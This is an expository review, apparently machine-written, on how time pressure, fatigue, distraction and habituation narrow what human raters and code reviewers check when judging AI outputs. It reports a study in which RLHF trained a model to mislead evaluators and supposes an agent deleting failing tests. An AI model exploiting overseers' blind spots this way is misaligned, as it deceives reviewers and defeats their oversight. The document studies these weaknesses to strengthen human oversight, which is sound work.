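# Time Pressure and Cognitive Load in Human Oversight of AI Outputs

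## What an overseer compares when judging an AI output

In human oversight of AI, people judge what AI systems produce, either to train those systems or to check their work. The overseer may be a contractor choosing the better of two chatbot answers, or a programmer approving a command before an AI agent runs it. In both jobs, people often work quickly, with divided attention, and for long stretches. Whether they catch a mistake depends on what they think to look for, which these conditions may change.

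### How human judgments train and check AI systems

The best-known use of human judgment in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, overseers called raters give feedback on a model's outputs, commonly by picking the better of two. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then use the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any output. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher.

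A simple formula usually links the labels to the scores. If $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the scores of outputs $a$ and $b$, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer $a$ with probability

$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, and the odds of choosing $a$ rise as its score lead grows. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The final system learns about good and bad outputs from this process only through those choices, so a fault that raters regularly overlook doesn't lower an output's score.

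People also check AI agents while they work. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands, and may pause to ask for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 software developers who use coding agents. It found that 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote. Approving even a small step well is demanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions. An agent's developers can also use these approvals in training, so checking the agent can become part of teaching it.

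People still judge AI outputs, even though AI models can judge them too, partly because people and models make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three raters and to AI models. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the Sonnet model 65.3%, but on 12.7% of the questions the committee was right and the model wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which both sides err, so these figures don't describe oversight in general. Still, they show that human judgment adds information that a model's judgment lacks. Shi and colleagues also argue that people's limits under time pressure contribute to errors of judgment, and that training then builds these errors into the AI system.

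### When the system is better at the task than the overseer

Overseers increasingly judge AI outputs without knowing more than the model that produced them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a model writing a program for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. More time does not always solve this. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, which make up much of alignment research.

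Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably or cheaply check unaided. UK AISI describes the general idea as turning a hard judgment into easier ones that people can make reliably. Such a method usually follows a protocol, a fixed procedure that determines what the overseer sees, in what order, and what question they answer. Three protocols matter most here.

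A critique lists possible flaws in an output and is usually written by another AI model. The overseer reads it next to the output and decides which flaws are real.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues to a judge for one answer, which may be wrong. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for how well judges do when they hear only one side.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would not have found alone.

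All three work, if they work, by putting something in front of overseers that they would otherwise not have considered.

### The comparison set

A rater has a few minutes to decide whether a model-written program is correct. Given a list of prices and the value of a gift card, the program should determine whether two different items on the list together cost exactly the value of the card. It starts by reading the first price on the list, then adds every price to every price and outputs "yes" if any sum matches.

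The program works on most short lists. With prices of 10, 20 and 35, it correctly returns "yes" for a card worth 30 and "no" for a card worth 31. A rater who tries only these two cases will approve the program. Other raters who are no cleverer might happen to think of a different case.

| What the rater thinks to try | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three short price lists | Right answers | Approve |
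| An empty list | The program crashes, because there is no first price | Reject |
| A list of 200,000 prices | Forty billion additions, which take well over ten minutes | Reject, if speed matters |
| One item at 25 and a card worth 50 | "Yes": the program has counted the same item twice | Reject |
| A simpler program that goes through the list once, remembering the prices it has passed | The two programs disagree on some lists | Reject |

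The fourth row shows a misread specification. The task asked for two *different* items, but the program doesn't require them to be different. The simpler program in the last row is a rival answer rather than a test like the others. It serves much the same purpose, because whoever thinks of it can run both programs on random lists and look for disagreements without first guessing where the fault lies.

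The comparison set is the alternatives an overseer actually considers when judging an output: other answers, other readings of the question, and ways the output could be wrong. The program and the standard of correctness are the same in every row of the table. Only the comparison set differs, and the verdict changes with it.

For a yes-or-no check like this one, a smaller set mostly increases the risk of false approval, which means accepting a wrong output. Suppose a program has three faults, and each independently has a one-in-two chance of coming to the rater's mind. The rater then misses all three and approves the program one time in eight. If hurry lowers that chance to one in five, the rater approves it about half the time. If the program has only one fault, even an unhurried rater approves it half the time. So the fewer faults a model leaves in its work, the more the verdict depends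 on one particular fault coming to mind.

A rater can also make the opposite error, rejecting a correct program because they considered only one reading of the specification, and it was the wrong one. In rankings, which produce preference labels, the error has no fixed direction. Suppose one program is slow but safe on empty lists, and another is fast but prone to crash on them. A rater will prefer the slow program if they think only of empty lists and the fast one if they think only of long lists.

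In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired ten students with Python experience to judge solutions to programming problems, giving them ten minutes per program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple, with no large numbers or long strings. The benchmark's own test suites, written by people without a time limit, averaged 34 tests per problem.

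The researchers then rewarded a small coding model for passing just the two simplest tests in each suite. This rule imitated the students' judgment fairly well. Their verdicts correlated more closely with it (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), and nearly as closely as they did with each other's verdicts (0.63). After the model was trained, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more often correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model made fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, so the remaining faults lay outside what the students checked.

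This is the clearest evidence that a thin comparison set can do damage in training, but it doesn't show that the time limit made the set thin. Every student had the same ten minutes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hurry from that of inexperience or a habit of writing easy tests. Here, *narrowing* means a reduction of the comparison set caused by the conditions of judgment rather than by the output. A rater who would never think of an empty list, even when rested and unhurried, has a small comparison set, but not a narrowed one. Showing narrowing requires comparing the same kind of rater, on the same kind of output, under different conditions.

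### Time pressure, cognitive load, fatigue and habituation

People tend to lump these conditions together as "overworked raters", though they arise differently and call for different remedies.

Time pressure means having, or merely feeling that one has, less time than the judgment needs. Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners even when nobody has set a deadline. The obvious remedy is more time, or pay that doesn't penalize raters for working slowly.

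Cognitive load is the demand on attention and on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. It can come from the task itself, as when a program has six functions that all change the same list, or from something alongside the task, such as repeated chat notifications. An extra five minutes may help a rater check the program, but the rater still has to keep all six functions in mind at once.

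Fatigue is a decline in effort or performance that builds up with time on task and goes away with rest. A rater shows fatigue if, given the same ten minutes to review the gift-card program each time, they think of the empty list in the first hour of a shift, fail to think of it in the sixth, and think of it again the next morning.

Habituation is reduced scrutiny after many similar, mostly unproblematic cases, and rest does not necessarily reverse it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code and found that they approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience. Some of this may be sensible, because attention is limited and a program is probably fine if the previous ninety-nine were. However, reviewers are there to catch the rare faulty program.

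Everyday terms don't always match these distinctions. Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe users approving one agent prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. From that description, much of the effect seems to be habituation, since it builds with the number of unremarkable prompts and not necessarily with the hours worked. An organisation that took "fatigue" literally might schedule more breaks and see no improvement.

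The conditions can also cause one another. A tired rater reads more slowly, so ten minutes that were ample in the morning are barely enough by the evening. A measured drop in quality late in the day could then result from fatigue, the time pressure it causes, or both.

### The rater's state as a hidden variable

A preference label normally records the two outputs and the rater's choice, but not the rater's state, such as having ninety seconds left or having already judged two hundred pairs that day. That state is a hidden variable, meaning that it affects the label but isn't stored with it. Anyone who uses the label later therefore reads it as a fact about the outputs alone.

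*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the general form of this problem, which it calls "hidden context": anything that influences feedback but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week, when the data don't include the date. The hour of the rater's shift could be hidden context in the same way. The value a person places on an output is written $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the output and $z$ is the hidden context. The reward model receives only $a$, so it must fit a single score $u(a)$ to choices made under many values of $z$.

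Time pressure could add random error to raters' labels or bias them in one direction. Casper and colleagues give the usual formal model of feedback, $y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon)$, in which the response $y$ depends on the human $\mathcal{H}$, the example $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$. If hurrying only made raters more erratic, the effect would belong in $\epsilon$, and much of the harm would average out with enough labels. But if hurried raters tend to forget the same cases, such as empty lists and very long ones, their labels will be biased, and collecting more under the same conditions only fits the reward model more closely to the wrong scores. Casper and colleagues describe a related effect, in which raters who lack the time or attention to take in some of the information in an output can end up judging it as if they had never been shown that information.

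### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Researchers at UK AISI and Harvard have put these concerns into a wider frame. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, start from the observation that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data and learning from preferences to auditing systems and overseeing them at work. Yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgments, they argue, remain "strikingly under-examined". They propose a research programme on five bottlenecks:

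- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- expertise-limited verification

The second and fifth bottlenecks would remain even if every rater were rested and had ample time, because people would still disagree about values and some raters still could not follow a proof. Time pressure, cognitive load and fatigue most directly worsen the limits on attention and throughput. Limited counterfactual reasoning is closely related to the comparison set, because asking what a program would do with an empty list means reasoning about a case that is not in front of the rater.

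These are two separate items in the list, but they may be connected. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by an overlapping group, mentions one possible link, which is that people often satisfice, meaning they stop searching at the first option that seems good enough. A rater who stops after two passed tests is satisficing. If raters stop there because their attention is scarce, more time and fewer distractions should help them think of the missing alternatives. If they stop for some other reason, a rested rater with a free afternoon will still write two or three easy tests and approve the program, and the alternatives will have to come from somewhere else.

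## How time limits and divided attention change the alternatives people consider

Psychologists began testing how time pressure and distraction affect judgment long before anyone trained AI systems on human ratings. Their participants were mostly students, and the tasks were small, such as guessing what a customer would order or choosing a car from a table of figures, often within a few seconds. None of these experiments involved AI, but they gave comparable people the same task under different conditions, which the study by Wen and colleagues could not do.

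Time limits and divided attention can lead people to consider fewer alternatives or to leave out particular kinds. Even when people consider the same alternatives, they may skim the information about each one or fail to reject a claim they have already accepted.

Some researchers studying these effects directly recorded which options people looked at or named. Others recorded only people's answers and inferred which options they had considered. This inference is riskier, because people can answer badly after considering few options or after considering many and choosing poorly among them.

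### Fewer alternatives

In one experiment, 101 students solved decision problems on a computer while the researchers tracked which alternatives they looked at. Some students were under stress, but none had a time limit. Those under stress more often answered before they had considered every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically, whether or not they could control the source of the stress. How students scanned the alternatives was related to whether they solved the problems correctly.

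The stressed students stopped searching early even though they had time left, so a reviewer could presumably do the same without any deadline. But because the students were not short of time, the experiment does not test the effect of a deadline.

Research on deadlines has relied more on a measure calculated from people's probability estimates. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to 100%, but people's estimates usually add up to more, a pattern psychologists call subadditivity. In *Probability judgment and subadditivity*, Dougherty and Hunter (2003) found that the excess was larger in people with less working memory and grew under time constraints. They proposed that people judge how likely something is by recalling the alternatives and comparing it with them. People with less working memory can include fewer alternatives in the comparison, and a deadline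 stops the recall early. Dougherty and Hunter measured the inflated estimates, but they assumed the missing alternatives as part of their model.

### Why a shorter list raises confidence

Support theory, a standard account of probability judgment, makes the link between the two explicit. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, write it as

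$$p(H_a, H_b) = \frac{s(H_a)}{s(H_a) + s(H_b)}.$$

Here $H_a$ is the possibility a person is judging, $H_b$ is everything else that might be true, and $s$ is how strong the evidence for each seems. The person has to recall the possibilities in $H_b$, and any they leave out add nothing to the fraction's denominator.

Suppose the gift-card program has at most one of two faults: it is too slow, or it counts the same item twice. The evidence gives "correct" a support of 3 and each fault a support of 1. A rater who thinks of both faults puts the chance that the program is correct at 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. A rater who thinks only of slowness puts it at 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If both approve anything they consider at least 70% likely to be correct, only the second rater approves the program, even though both saw the same code and weighed the evidence in the same way.

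The example also shows why researchers add up the probabilities people assign. Someone who judges each possibility in turn, comparing it with only one rival, will give 75% to "correct" and 25% to each fault, for a total of 125%. So if deadlines and distractions shorten the list of alternatives people consider, the totals should rise.

Sprenger and colleagues tested the effect of distraction using an imaginary diner. In their first experiment, 167 people saw what four regular customers ordered over 50 days, each from his own menu of eight dishes. They then judged how likely each customer was to order each dish while remembering between one and eight letters. Their estimates for a customer's eight dishes added up to 262% with one letter to remember and 272% with eight. The difference was statistically reliable but small.

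A more demanding distraction gave a somewhat larger effect. In the second experiment, 73 students made their judgments while pressing keys to match a series of tones. When the tones came in a fixed order, the estimates summed to 177%, and when the order was random they summed to 192%. (The researchers left two dishes per menu out of this analysis, so the correct total was 88%.)

It is less clear that these people had fewer dishes in mind. In the first experiment, they also filled in the missing letters of dish names, a rough measure of what the judgments had brought to mind. The number of names they completed did not depend on how many letters they were remembering. Perhaps distracted people still think of the alternatives but can't use all of them at once. Sprenger and colleagues say their data cannot settle this. The answer would affect the remedy, because a notepad would help a rater who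 thinks of five faults and loses track of three, but not one who thinks of only two.

In the third experiment, the researchers did count alternatives, but this time 101 students matched the tones while learning what the customers ordered. They then listed the dishes they remembered and made their judgments with full attention. Students who had learned under the heavier load recalled fewer dishes and gave higher totals. Students who recalled more dishes tended to give lower totals (the correlation was −0.47 for one type of menu and −0.33 for the other). Once the researchers controlled for the number of dishes recalled, the effect of load on the totals disappeared.

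This result is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a short list of alternatives inflates confidence. It applies better to a rater who read the specification while answering messages than to one who is interrupted while judging. It also contradicted the theory behind the study, because the researchers' computer model of memory and judgment had predicted that poorer learning would lower the totals.

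Random error could produce the same rise in totals without any alternatives going missing. Suppose people estimate how often a customer orders pancakes by recalling his breakfasts, and misremember each one with probability $d$, so that some pancake breakfasts turn into something else and some other breakfasts turn into pancakes. If the true share of pancakes is $P$, the average estimate will be

$$P(1-d) + (1-P)d = P + d(1-2P),$$

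which is too high whenever $P$ is below one half. Across eight dishes the estimates will sum to $1 + 6d$. An error rate of 27% then gives the 262% of the first experiment, and one of just under 29% gives the 272%. On this view, distraction only has to make memory very slightly noisier. The poor recall in the third experiment would be another symptom of bad memory, and need not have caused the inflated judgments.

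These explanations make different predictions about anything more likely than not. Forgetting alternatives raises every estimate, whereas random error lowers estimates above 50%. The diner experiments can't distinguish between them because no dish made up as much as half of a customer's orders. This gap matters for oversight because a rater who checks mostly good work starts out believing that an output is probably correct, and only the forgetting explanation predicts that distraction will make the rater more confident.

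Load also had no reliable effect on how well people in the first experiment ranked dishes by how often a customer ordered them, although distracted people gave higher numbers. If raters are similar, distraction may harm approvals, which depend on how sure someone is, more than choices between two outputs.

Considering an implausible alternative can make people more confident in a likely one, although support theory implies that each alternative they consider should lower their confidence in the rest. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students how likely it was that pizza had come top in a survey of children's favourite dinners. On an 11-point scale, the average answer was 9.43 when the only other option was hamburger, and 9.96 when the list also included eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Ratings were higher with the longer list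 on nine of the ten questions. One explanation is that pizza looks stronger next to options that nobody would choose. Across six experiments, the effect appeared in verbal ratings and bets, but not in numerical probabilities, and time pressure made it larger.

Time pressure can also change how much weight people give each alternative. A person who holds 17 of the 59 tickets in a raffle has about a 29% chance of winning, however the five other players divide the remaining 42. Yet Windschitl and Chambers describe an earlier study in which people felt surer of winning when the others held 8, 8, 9, 8 and 9 tickets than when they held 7, 6, 16, 6 and 7. People seem to compare themselves mainly with the strongest rival. In two experiments with similar raffles, reported in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, Windschitl and Krizan (2005) found that people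 relied more on this shortcut under time pressure.

People in the raffles could see every alternative, so memory was not the problem. A hurried rater with a complete list of possible faults might still judge the output by the most obvious fault. A list of three far-fetched faults could even leave the rater more confident than no list would.

### Alternatives that drop out by kind

Pressure may also make people overlook some kinds of alternatives more than others. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) compared what people believe is possible on reflection with what they assume by default. In three studies, adults often treated immoral and irrational acts as impossible by default, even though everyone knows on reflection that, for example, a man who is short of money could steal some. People who have to answer quickly are more likely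 to give the default response.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, found the same effect using reaction times in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data. The effect depended on how immoral the act was, with torturing a child as the most immoral example. They also set some of the acts in a war, where killing an enemy soldier is allowed. They expected this to change which acts people treated as possible, but it didn't do so in the way they had predicted.

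This may also apply to misconduct by AI systems. A coding agent that has to make failing tests pass could delete the tests, and a hurried reviewer might never consider this because no decent colleague would do it. The war result adds to the worry because it suggests that a setting with different norms may not be enough to change what people assume.

But this is an inference with two gaps. The participants judged acts that the researchers described to them, whereas the reviewer has to think of the deleted tests unprompted. The acts were also performed by humans, and people may hold no moral expectations of software, in which case nothing would stop them from imagining that it cheats. Or they may assume software can't cheat, and overlook the possibility even when they have plenty of time.

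### Skimming and filtering

People with too little time to examine everything have to decide what to leave out. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson used simulations to compare ways of choosing between options. The textbook method is to score every option on every attribute, weight the scores by importance and add them up. When time was short, several cruder methods picked better options than this one.

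A choice among five job candidates, with time to read only two full applications, shows why. Someone using the textbook method would read two applications in full and learn nothing about the other three candidates, while someone who compared all five on relevant experience alone would have a rough idea of each. Payne and colleagues also traced what information people looked up, and found that people tended to use the methods that the simulations had shown to be efficient. Other experiments have found that hurried people look up less information overall and compare options one attribute at a time instead of studying each option as a whole.

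A rater with two long answers and little time might reasonably do the same and check only whether each answer reaches the right conclusion. The rater still compares both answers, but will miss any fault that doesn't change the conclusion, such as an invented reference.

In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave students a sum of money and tracked their eyes as they chose between a gamble and a certain outcome. For example, when students had 60 yuan and a one-in-four chance of keeping all of it, the certain outcome was described either as "keep 15 yuan" or as the equivalent "lose 45 yuan". People tend to take the certain option when the wording mentions a gain and to gamble when it mentions a loss. When the students had one second to choose instead of unlimited time, they looked at fewer places and for less time, and the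 wording had a stronger effect on their choices.

People looked less partly because a second allows only a few glances. The first experiment was also small, with 26 students in the final analysis. The stronger effect of wording is more interesting because it suggests that hurried people didn't do the subtraction that would have shown the two descriptions were equivalent. A hurried overseer could likewise treat "two tests still fail" and "98 of 100 tests pass" as different facts.

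Other research conflicts. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure weakened framing effects or made no difference to them, and a meta-analysis covering four decades in which the effect of time pressure on risky choices varied widely with the task. They also mention brain-imaging studies suggesting that people under time pressure process information faster. If so, a mild deadline might not narrow the comparison set, because people could consider the same alternatives faster until they can't speed up any further.

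### Accepting a claim and failing to reject it

An overseer may have the right alternative available and still not act on it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people form a first impression automatically and then correct it, and that only the correction takes effort. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* describes one of their tests. Someone who sees a sad-looking woman first infers that she is a gloomy person, then takes into account that her dog has just died. People who were busy with another task made the first inference but did not correct it.

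Gilbert's group similarly argued that people accept a statement as true as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that a distracted reader may never reach. AI outputs contain many claims that a rater could accept this way. For example, a model may write that its program "handles empty lists", and a rater whose attention is divided may keep believing this without testing it.

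*An indirect debiasing method* (Lee, 2019) tested whether people could use a helpful hint while distracted. As the hint, Lee flashed words such as "probability" and "ratio" to some students, too briefly for them to notice. Students then read that 17.6% of a group were professors, followed by a description of one member who sounded like a typical professor. People usually rely on the description and neglect the percentage. The hint led students to give more weight to the percentage if they were remembering a two-digit number, but it made no difference if they were remembering nine digits.

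If this is right, reminding overloaded raters to consider other explanations may achieve little, because they need spare attention to act on the reminder. But the evidence is thin. The final analysis covered 102 students in four groups, and effects of words that people don't consciously see have often been hard to replicate. An open instruction to a rater might also work better than a hidden word. In both Lee's experiment and Gilbert's, the researchers inferred the missing correction from people's final judgments, so they did not observe whether people had considered the alternative and dismissed it or had never considered it.

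### When a short list works well

Time pressure weakens some biases. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior option draws people towards the option it most resembles. Suppose one car has better mileage and another has a smoother ride. Adding a third car that rides as smoothly as the second but has worse mileage draws people towards the second, even though the addition should change nothing because nobody has a reason to buy the third. In the related compromise effect, people favour an option because it lies between two extremes.

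Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, gave 164 students two, four, six or eight seconds to look at three products before choosing one. The attraction effect was absent at two seconds and strongest at eight. The compromise effect appeared only in students who had at least six seconds. Pettibone also describes an earlier experiment in which a 15-second limit reduced the compromise effect.

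However, students who had two seconds picked the plainly inferior product 19% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had eight seconds. The hurried students probably avoided the bias because they had not yet worked out which product was inferior.

The bias may not be a mistake. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, point out that people can only estimate roughly what an option is worth. If so, noticing that one option clearly beats another gives them useful information. In their model, a chooser who uses such comparisons does better on average than one who relies on rough estimates alone, and sometimes switches preference when a third option appears. People who stop showing this effect under time pressure may therefore be losing information.

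These results seem to clash with those of Windschitl and Chambers, who found that time pressure increased the influence of poor alternatives. The results probably differ because some poor alternatives take longer to recognise than others. People can see at once that grilled fish won't be children's favourite dinner, but to find the inferior car they have to compare several pairs of numbers. A hurried rater may therefore be swayed by an absurd alternative and miss the significance of one that takes work to assess.

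Searching less can also be a sensible response to limited time. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people choose repeatedly between four options with different, unknown payoffs. In some rounds people had unlimited time, and in others they had 0.4 seconds per choice. Under time pressure they varied their choices less, and the odds that they would repeat the previous choice were 40% higher. They were also less willing to try the options they were most uncertain about. They won less as a result, but Wu and colleagues consider the adjustment reasonable because thinking about uncertain options takes time that people didn't have.

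This study is informative about narrowing because the researchers could see which options people tried. Deadlines may not always have this effect, since Wu and colleagues also cite experiments in which time pressure or mental load made people explore more. A narrower focus also sometimes helps. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people under time pressure predicted the more likely outcome more often, which improved their results.

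However, people don't always adjust well. *When time is money* examined decisions in which taking longer has a cost, even without a fixed deadline. People mostly adapted to this, but those told to aim for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those told to save effort. Raters who earn a fixed sum per item and are told to be careful face a similar conflict.

The strongest case for considering only a few options comes from sport. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed that people in familiar situations do well to choose one of the first options that come to mind. Through experience, people come to associate the situation with good options, so these tend to come up early, and thinking longer mostly adds worse ones. In *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 handball players, those who preferred to decide by intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred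 to deliberate, and the experts were the most intuitive.

This research measures the alternatives directly, since players name the options they can think of. But comparing intuitive and deliberate players does not show how a deadline affects either group. *The effect of time constraint on anticipation decision making* notes that few researchers in this field have deliberately varied the time available.

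The advantage of a short list also depends on having the right cues. In another study, people had to anticipate what would happen next. Those who named more options did worse when they watched video, but not when they watched an animation, which left them to rely on context without cues from the players' posture. The researchers concluded that good anticipation with the animation depended on being able to think of the relevant alternatives. A programmer reviewing a familiar kind of bug may have the right cues, but a rater judging a proof in an unfamiliar field is more likely to lack them.

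A handball player choosing a pass needs only one good option and gains little by looking further once it comes to mind, but an overseer who wants to approve a program also has to rule out every serious fault, including the unusual ones. In the diner experiments, people recalled the most frequent dishes first and the rarer ones later, if at all. A hurried rater will probably think of common faults first too. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training had already made those faults rarer.

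## How judgments change over a long session and over months of reviewing

Deadlines and distractions affect individual judgments. An overseer's standards can also drift over a shift, or over months of reviewing the same AI system.

Suppose a programmer approved 60% of an agent's changes in January and approves 72% in June. The programmer may be approving more because they are tired from reviewing all day. They may have stopped looking closely after hundreds of harmless changes (habituation). Or they may trust the agent more because its earlier changes proved reliable.

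The approval rate cannot separate these explanations. Suppose the programmer approves every correct change. If a share $f$ of the changes is faulty and the programmer catches a share $c$ of those, the approval rate is $1 - fc$, and very different values of $f$ and $c$ can give the same approval rate.

| | Changes that are faulty | Faults the programmer catches | Changes approved | Changes approved although faulty |
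|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| June, if the agent has improved | 35% | 80% | 72% | 7% |
| June, if the programmer checks less well | 50% | 56% | 72% | 22% |

A log of approvals looks the same in both versions of June, although false approvals fell in one and more than doubled in the other. Someone has to know independently which changes were faulty to tell the two apart. Knowing when people rested also helps distinguish fatigue from habituation.

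### Scoring for hours at a time

Scoring language tests closely resembles labelling data, because testing companies pay people to score similar answers for hours. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 people who scored recordings from the TOEFL, an English test. They worked under four schedules, which differed in shift length and in how long raters worked without a break. Of about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure mistakes directly.

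Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or sessions tended to be more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. These results fit the definition of fatigue used here, since performance depended on how long people had gone without rest.

Most other studies have no true scores and can show only whether marks went up or down. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, had four experienced teachers mark 28 essays over about three hours without a break. Two of the teachers marked the essays in reverse order. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average mark rose from 4.7 for the first four essays to 7.0 for the last four, while the number of comments fell from about 22 per essay to 14. Most comments were criticisms, so teachers who found less to criticise gave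 higher marks. Three of the four agreed that fatigue had made them more lenient, although the interviewers had suggested this in the question.

Four teachers are too few to settle the matter. Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe an earlier study in which three raters marked essays on screen for four hours. Those raters said they were tired, but their scores showed no sign of fatigue.

University teachers, by contrast, seem to get stricter as they grade. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that work graded later in a sequence got lower marks and harsher, less polite comments. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference at three to four points out of 100. Long sessions may make some people generous and others irritable, so neither a steady approval rate nor a rising one shows whether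 raters are tired.

### Watching for rare faults

Overseers who check mostly good work can also get worse at catching the occasional error as a session goes on. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

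People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for tools hidden among other objects. They missed a far larger share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained one than when 50% did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop searching sooner, so this can happen even when they aren't tired.

The effect may differ in size for code review, because finding a fault in a program takes reasoning, while finding a tool in a picture takes perception. If the effect does occur in code review, even a well-rested reviewer will be bad at catching the one faulty program in a hundred. As agents make fewer mistakes, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

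### The dispute over decision fatigue

The bolder idea of decision fatigue holds that making decisions is itself tiring, and that people who have made many of them start to favour whatever is easy or safe. The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Prisoners were much more likely to be released if the board heard them early in the day, and their chances returned to the early-morning level after lunch. The order of the cases seemed to be random, so the researchers concluded that tired judges fell back on refusing parole.

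Critics doubted that the cases were heard in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who rarely win parole, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that sensible planning could produce part of the rise in refusals toward the end of a session. Hearings that end in release take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will fill the last few minutes with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Later studies of courts have had mixed results, and much of the debate is now about how large the effect is.

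*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strongest tests so far. This registered report covers 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. Calls reach the nurses in an essentially random order, so the main objection to the parole study does not apply.

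The researchers compared nurses near the end of the morning shift with colleagues who had just arrived and were working alongside them in the early afternoon. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls, while the second had been there for about half an hour and had taken four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break. If decision fatigue were real, tired nurses should more often give their usual rating for a given type of complaint, or choose a more urgent one to be safe.

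They did neither, and in all four main tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. In earlier data from the same service, a simple comparison of ratings by time of day showed a pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but this could be a false positive because different kinds of patients may call at different hours. Anyone who looks for an afternoon slump in a labelling log risks the same mistake.

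The study did not check whether the nurses' ratings were right. Tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing either measure much.

Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and recorded possible lapses, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other. Lapses did not become more common as doctors worked more days in a row, but each additional patient raised the odds of a lapse that day by about 11%. Kruer and colleagues take this as a warning about workload.

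That warning is weaker than it looks, because a doctor with more patients has more chances for a lapse. Lapses occurred on 23% of days, and the median workload was 13 patients. If every patient carried the same independent risk, a fourteenth would raise the odds of a lapse that day by about 9%, even if the quality of care stayed the same. Counting a rater's mistakes per day instead of per item creates the same problem.

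*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a finance study of 605,835 earnings forecasts. Analysts were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb on days when they issued many forecasts. But time pressure could explain this without any fatigue, because a busy day also leaves less time for each forecast.

The best test therefore gives little support to the general claim that hours of decisions push professionals towards easy or cautious choices. There is better evidence that people lose accuracy over long, unbroken stretches of similar items, and it comes from work that resembles labelling. Both findings could be true, because the nurses spoke to a new person on every call and had almost five minutes between calls, which may have kept them alert.

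### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

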